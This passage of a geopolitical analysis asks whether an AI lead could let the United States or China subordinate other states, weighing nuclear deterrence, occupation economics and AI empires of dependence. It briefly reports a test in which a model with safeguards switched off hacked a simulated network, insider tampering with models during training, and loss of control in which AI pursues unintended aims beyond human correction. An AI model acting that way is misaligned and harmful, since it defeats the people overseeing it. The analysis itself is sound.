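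Fearon compares conflicts between non-nuclear powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a country facing subordination would care a great deal. Fearon does not think deterrence protects everything, so a leader in AI might still seize marginal territory or defeat countries without nuclear weapons.

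Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that some of the tracking problems may be impossible for any computer to solve. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he also expects AI to help hide weapons, as a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy is unsure that the problems are strictly impossible, and that caution seems right. Deterrence can survive without proof that they are, as long as the attacker is unsure of finding the weapons.

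The most detailed reply, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), argues that second-strike forces have survived because neutralising them is too expensive, rather than physically impossible. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the leader's cost to $100,000 per interceptor, its rival would spend more on each new missile than the leader spent to stop it.

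Pimpale's own figures fall short of that. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Even a tenfold cut looks optimistic. Research and administration make up about half to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free and no other cost changed, the companies' total costs would fall only two- to threefold.

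But a rich enough leader would not need cheap interceptors. By the end of the previous section's growth example, the larger economy was about 50 times the size of the smaller one, so it could spend ten times as much on stopping each missile as its rival spent on building it and still win the contest. Pimpale's argument is therefore more convincing if the leader has already outgrown its rival, provided the rival cannot multiply its decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

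Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that speed is a more serious problem for the sceptics, whose argument assumes that a threatened country has time to adapt. It probably would if the leader had to fill the oceans with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, because others could see the work in progress. But if AI became much better at interpreting images the leader already had, a rival might not know that its launchers were exposed. In a partial precedent, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, and Moscow was slow to respond, though the Americans never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once.

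Superintelligence might also invent something that nobody has thought of. Fearon compares arguments in which AI can do anything physics allows to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. He is right that such arguments can't guide policy, but an invention of this kind is still possible. The sceptics have the better argument about the kind of lead that exists in late 2026, when a follower is months behind and can adapt. Their argument would be much weaker if one country's military research were decades ahead.

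### Hacking and code-breaking in 2026

Two announcements in December 2026 showed how quickly AI is improving at tasks that matter to armed forces. On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network on their own. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

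The model had some help, because the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. Even so, the result suggests that expert hacking is becoming cheap, which is alarming for companies and public services. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear forces, because their most important systems have little or no connection to the internet, specialists monitor them, and an attacker cannot practise on them. Chinese models also trail American ones in hacking by only months, so China could soon use similar tools to find and repair its own weaknesses.

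On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. American agencies had sent a more confusing message three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

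This progress was fast. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two advances in attacking cryptography, but neither affected any system in use. By December, the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on.

The December discovery is the nearest thing so far to the secret advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts. For a time, one government and two of its companies knew about weaknesses that other governments may not have discovered. Depending on which systems are affected, this could help Washington read foreign messages, as the rigged Crypto AG machines once did. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so a Chinese laboratory might too. Newer encryption standards do not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. A government that also switched would protect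 its future messages, though perhaps not those that others had already recorded.

Breaking into a country's networks also does not, by itself, defeat it. When Russian hackers disabled Ukraine's satellite modems in 2022, the Ukrainian army switched to Starlink and fought on. Against a nuclear power, hacking would be most dangerous when combined with a physical attack. Stolen messages could help the attacker locate weapons, and delaying the defender's orders by even an hour could give the attacker's missiles time to arrive. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications recovered.

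### What the laggard does meanwhile

A country that feared losing its deterrent would act before it knew whether the sceptics were right. It could build more warheads, disperse its launchers, give local commanders authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack. Each step would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

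The laggard could also attack the leader's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks already deters any country from trying to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, for example by using insiders to tamper with a model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack power plants and cooling systems with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Building data centres underground to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. To keep the threats from causing a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on how such a conflict would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

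This kind of deterrence depends on knowing when to act. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not that a model inside it is about to become superintelligent, especially if the progress comes from better algorithms. Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

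Bombing would probably cause a longer delay, but it could start a nuclear war. Governments have bombed nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but only in countries without nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's programme before its first bomb test, but decided against it. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres is therefore hard to believe in normal times. It would become more credible if the laggard thought it was about to lose its independence, because it would then have more at stake than the leader, as in Fearon's auction.

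### One winner, a war or no winner at all

Amadori and his co-authors, who described the dominance doctrine, have also modelled what happens if governments race to superintelligence without an agreement to limit it. They assume that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing. They expect one of three outcomes: the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, people lose control of the AI, or countries that are behind expect defeat and start a major war.

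In this model, middle powers can neither keep up with the superpowers nor force them to stop. They can join one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron wins, controls its AI and avoids a devastating war. If, say, the patron had a 60 percent chance of winning, and then an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other two conditions, the wager would succeed about 38 percent of the time. Even if it did succeed, the ally would have no protection against its patron and could end up subordinate to it in defence or trade.

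The model's conclusions depend on its premise that access to AI capability overwhelmingly determines who wins. Past wars give reasons to doubt this. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a great power could gain enough from AI to win a war but still suffer heavy losses. The model mostly excludes this outcome, in which one country is well ahead but nuclear weapons still protect its rival.

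A superintelligence that could plan operations, run factories and control millions of weapons would remove some of the limits people faced in fighting these wars. But building the weapons would still take time, and the rival would still have its own. The assumption that the lead keeps growing is also unproven. American models have improved very quickly in 2026 without leaving the best Chinese ones far behind. The assumption may hold if one country automates research well before the others, but nothing so far shows that this is likely. Amadori and his co-authors themselves say that outcomes become much harder to predict if AI stops short of automating research.

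Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them, would upset the plans of winners and losers alike. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it the likely result of letting AI improve itself at full speed with today's safeguards. They fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of more than 10 percent rather than lose to a rival. For comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An essay for the Lowy Institute calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid that the other side will get it first.

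Not everyone agrees that the danger is so high, and nobody can calculate it the way Compton's colleagues could calculate theirs. But a race makes the danger harder to manage, because a leader that stops to test its AI gives up part of its lead. With a three-month lead, it could pause for at most three months before its rival caught up, unless the rival paused too.

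## Would a winner want to rule others, and could it afford to?

A country that won the race and kept control of its AI might still leave other countries alone. The best clues to what Washington or Beijing would do are what each says it wants from AI and how each already treats countries too weak to stop it.

### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objected that this treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. The historian Niall Ferguson notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that conflicted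 with the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance".

The administration seems to use "dominance" to mean market share, standards and military superiority. The plan's chapter on foreign policy is mostly about selling American technology to allies and keeping the best chips from China, and it does not propose governing any other country. In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the administration rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination". But in the same document it announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas. Under the corollary, the United States would stop outside rivals from owning strategically vital assets in the Western Hemisphere.

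The Chinese government presents its aims for AI differently to foreigners than to its own officials. In its July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, it called AI an international public good, and Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* reports that Xi Jinping took up the same theme in Shanghai in July 2026. At home, the State Council set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

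Chinese leaders also promise never to seek hegemony. Like the American rejection of domination, that promise required no sacrifice. A government that planned to subordinate other countries would have good reason not to announce it. The documents are better evidence of what officials are working on now, mainly chips, exports and standards in both countries, than of their long-term intentions.

### How they treat weaker states

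On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said the United States would "run the country" until a transition. In practice it left Maduro's government in place under his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, and took control of the government's main source of income, oil. Four days after the raid, the US energy secretary said Washington would sell Venezuela's oil "indefinitely" and hold the proceeds in accounts it controlled. Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators Caracas would submit a monthly budget before it could spend the money.

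This is closer to subordination than anything else either country has done with its power in recent years. European creditors controlled Egypt's revenue in much the same way in the 1870s. The Venezuelan arrangement would meet this report's definition of subordination if it lasted and Venezuela could not afford to end it. The United States did not need an AI lead to do this, although the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. *Empire Suicide Watch* (Schwartz 2026), an interview from May, counts six other countries that the United States had bombed within eighteen months. Trump does sometimes back down, as he did in January, when he threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland and then dropped the threat after talks with NATO's secretary-general.

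China has used less violence, but it has taken territory. It claims most of the South China Sea, and it rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that its claim to historic rights there had no legal basis. In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island, after a standoff between ships. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats at another reef, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough hit a Chinese coast guard ship. The Philippines has lost the use of some of its waters, but it has moved closer to Washington rather than change its foreign policy to suit Beijing, and in 2023 it opened four more bases to American troops.

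The United States and China already use force against neighbours that cannot resist them. A bigger lead would probably tempt them to do this more, but there is less reason to think they would do it everywhere. The United States acted in a region it claims as its own sphere, and China acted in waters it calls Chinese. Nothing in their conduct suggests that either wants to run Brazil's tax policy or Kenya's courts. But aims can change quickly; few people in 2023 expected an American president to demand Greenland.

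### The decline of conquest

States used to take each other over regularly. *State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, found that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were far fewer states then. Since 1945 violent state death has become very rare. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition reversed it within seven months.

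In a 2001 article on what he called the territorial integrity norm, Mark Zacher found that about 80 percent of wars over territory from 1648 to 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 percent from 1946 to 2000. He concluded that governments had come to accept that nobody should move a border by force, partly because the Western powers thought such changes led to major wars.

Dan Altman qualified this in 2020, finding that attempts to conquer whole countries have almost vanished but that governments still seize small pieces of land, especially places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the owner is less likely to fight. In an earlier study he counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a government gave up land because of a threat. China's behaviour fits his account well. It took Scarborough Shoal when nobody was stationed there,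 but it has not stormed the reef where a few Philippine marines live on a grounded ship. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv in 2022 does not fit, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not either.

One precedent suggests that the norm against conquest could survive a very large gap in power. In 1946 the United States made about half the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs, yet it gave the Philippines independence. But the norm depends on somebody being able to punish conquerors. A coalition could expel Iraq from Kuwait, but no coalition could expel a country that was decades ahead of everyone else in military technology. The norm would restrain that country only to the extent that the country itself believed in it.

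The norm against taking territory also protects states less than it seems to. Fazal argues that since 1945, governments that might once have annexed a neighbour have tended to replace its leaders instead, which is roughly what happened in Venezuela. The Philippines became independent under a trade law that, until the mid-1950s, barred it from changing its exchange rate without the American president's consent. Zacher would still count the Philippines as a success for the norm, since no border moved.

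### Does control pay?

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) is the main work arguing that a ruthless conqueror can profit from an industrial country. Under the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, or about a third of France's prewar annual output over a year. Few French people joined the resistance until late in the war, because anyone who joined faced terrible risks and could change little alone. Managers kept their factories open, and workers needed wages. Liberman argues that modern societies are easier to exploit than poor ones because they produce a larger surplus and because an invader can use their railways, police and record offices.

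Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, replied in 1999 that this was becoming less true of the richest countries. Their companies spread production across many countries, and much of their wealth lies in the skills of people who can emigrate or refuse to cooperate. An invader that captured Taiwan's chip factories intact, for example, would still need the engineers, as well as Dutch machines, spare parts and foreign software. Liberman's cases mostly involve coal, steel and farms, so Brooks is probably right about chips. But a conqueror could still take taxes, minerals and land from a country whose best engineers had fled.

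Suppressing resistance can cost an occupier more than it collects. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, found in 1995 that the hardest campaigns to keep order had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, Venezuela's 28 million people would require 560,000, more than two fifths of all active-duty American troops. This may help explain why Washington preferred to work through Rodríguez. Schwartz argues that empires have needed cooperation between the centre and the periphery, and he thinks Trump's aggression puts that cooperation at risk.

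### What AI would change

AI could make an occupation much cheaper. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) compared local unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it after protests, and in places that had bought more, weather that normally brings people onto the streets then led to fewer protests. This is good evidence that the technology helps a government that already has a large police force and everyone's identity records, but a foreign occupier might have neither. Surveillance can also fail. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used cheap drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns on Israel's border with Gaza, one of the most heavily monitored in the world, and broke through.

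*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can also distort an autocrat's decisions. People who are afraid to complain produce misleading data, and a system trained on that data will give the ruler falsely reassuring results. An occupier would have a worse version of this problem, since it knows the country less well and more people lie to it.

Automated labour would affect both the occupier's losses and its gains. If robots could guard pipelines, fewer of the occupier's soldiers would die, and voters at home would have less reason to object. If machines did the jobs of conquered workers, those workers could no longer hold up production by striking. But their labour would also be worth less to the conqueror, because it could build more machines at home.

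In a hypothetical country of 30 million people with an annual output of $600 billion, an occupier that collected 15 percent of output would receive $90 billion a year. By Quinlivan's ratio, it would need 600,000 people to keep order. At $1 million each per year, roughly what an American soldier in Afghanistan cost, it would spend $600 billion a year. If AI cut the number of people needed by 90 percent, the cost would fall to $60 billion and the occupier would gain $30 billion a year.

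That would still be a poor reason to occupy anyone. A leader with a $30 trillion economy growing 3 percent a year would gain as much from twelve days of its own growth. At 45 percent a year, the rate Robin Hanson calculated for an economy in which AI does all the work, it would take less than a day. Plunder therefore becomes less worthwhile even as it becomes easier.

Other motives would not shrink in the same way. A leading country might want particular places, such as mines, chip factories or sites for power stations. It might also want to stop everyone else from building AI that could threaten it, which would require inspectors in many countries and the means to punish evasion. Fear of rival AI is probably more likely to lead to lasting control, because it can justify an occupation that loses money. Germany's demands on occupied France helped pay for its war, but the Soviet Union kept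 control of Eastern Europe in the late 1970s even while selling its satellites oil well below the world price.

### Empires of dependence

Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of Oxford and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued in Foreign Affairs on 20 October 2026 that the United States and China are already building empires through AI. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they hold that whoever controls the best models gains influence over innovation, production, science and even advanced thought.

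虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a long Chinese translation, sets out their reasons. Software used to cost almost nothing to copy, but frontier AI requires scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, so only a few American and Chinese companies can produce it and everyone else is a user. Governments run public services on models they cannot inspect, and companies build products on a service that its owner could reprice or withdraw overnight. Congo and Indonesia supply minerals, and Kenyans and Filipinos label training data for a few dollars an hour. The article compares this to a plantation economy, and adds that Britain's power in the nineteenth century came less from its land than from coaling stations, straits, telegraph cables and the pound.

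Their own definition of an empire requires a centre that commands and a periphery that obeys, but most of what they describe is dependence. Washington's eighteen-day ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models won it no concession from any government. Still, they are right that either power could acquire many dependants without planning an empire.

They also argue that empires usually collapse from exhaustion rather than defeat. They propose a trilemma: a great power can afford any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare at home, but hardly all three. One example is Britain after 1945, which had debts of about 249 percent of GDP and gave up its empire while it built a welfare state. Their other British example is the *Dreadnought* of 1906, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain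 nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it introduced old-age pensions.

The *Dreadnought* shows that leading is expensive, but it is a weak example of a leader exhausting itself, because Britain won that race. By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army. Habsburg Spain, which the authors mention for its silver, would be a better example, because Philip II defaulted four times despite having the richest mines in the world.

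Ferguson (2025), in *Ferguson's Law*, argues that a great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be one. The United States did so in 2024, when net interest came to 3.1 percent of GDP and defence to 3.0 percent. During the second half of the Cold War, interest averaged 1.8 percent and defence 6.4 percent. Fortune (2026) expected interest payments to pass $1 trillion in 2026, and Ferguson projects that, under one set of assumptions, they will be nearly double the defence budget by 2049.

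He does not think the rule always holds. By his own account, US interest payments also exceeded defence spending from 1790 to 1809 and in the 1920s, and the country grew more powerful after both periods. Britain owed close to twice its GDP after the Napoleonic Wars, then dominated the following century. The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt is not a crushing burden on a state that owes it in its own currency. Britain was in trouble in 1956 because it needed dollars, which it could not print. The United States can print them, so it is unlikely to be forced into default, though printing them could cause inflation.

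Watt's more useful point is that Washington can always find dollars, but it can't create real resources such as electricity, chips and electricians in the same way. The three authors are more persuasive on this point. The United States has the best chips but an ageing grid, while China has plenty of power but a shortage of advanced chips. In a working paper on AI and security, Ferguson puts the investment that capital markets may have to finance at up to $9 trillion over five years, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed American projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Voters may also tire of foreign commitments. *The End of Primacy Without Pain* (Wertheim, 2026) finds that American aims abroad have become more demanding while Americans have wanted more attention to their own affairs.

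How much any of this would restrain a winner depends on growth. Suppose AI made the American economy grow by 10 percent a year. After seven years the economy would be almost twice as large, and today's interest bill would fall from 3.1 percent of GDP to about 1.6 percent, though investors would probably demand higher rates, which would raise the bill. A country that borrowed trillions for the race and gained only a few months' lead would be in serious danger of exhausting itself. But a country whose economy outgrew everyone else's could afford the debt, the fleet and the pensions. Its dependants would also be paying customers, unlike most of Britain's colonies.
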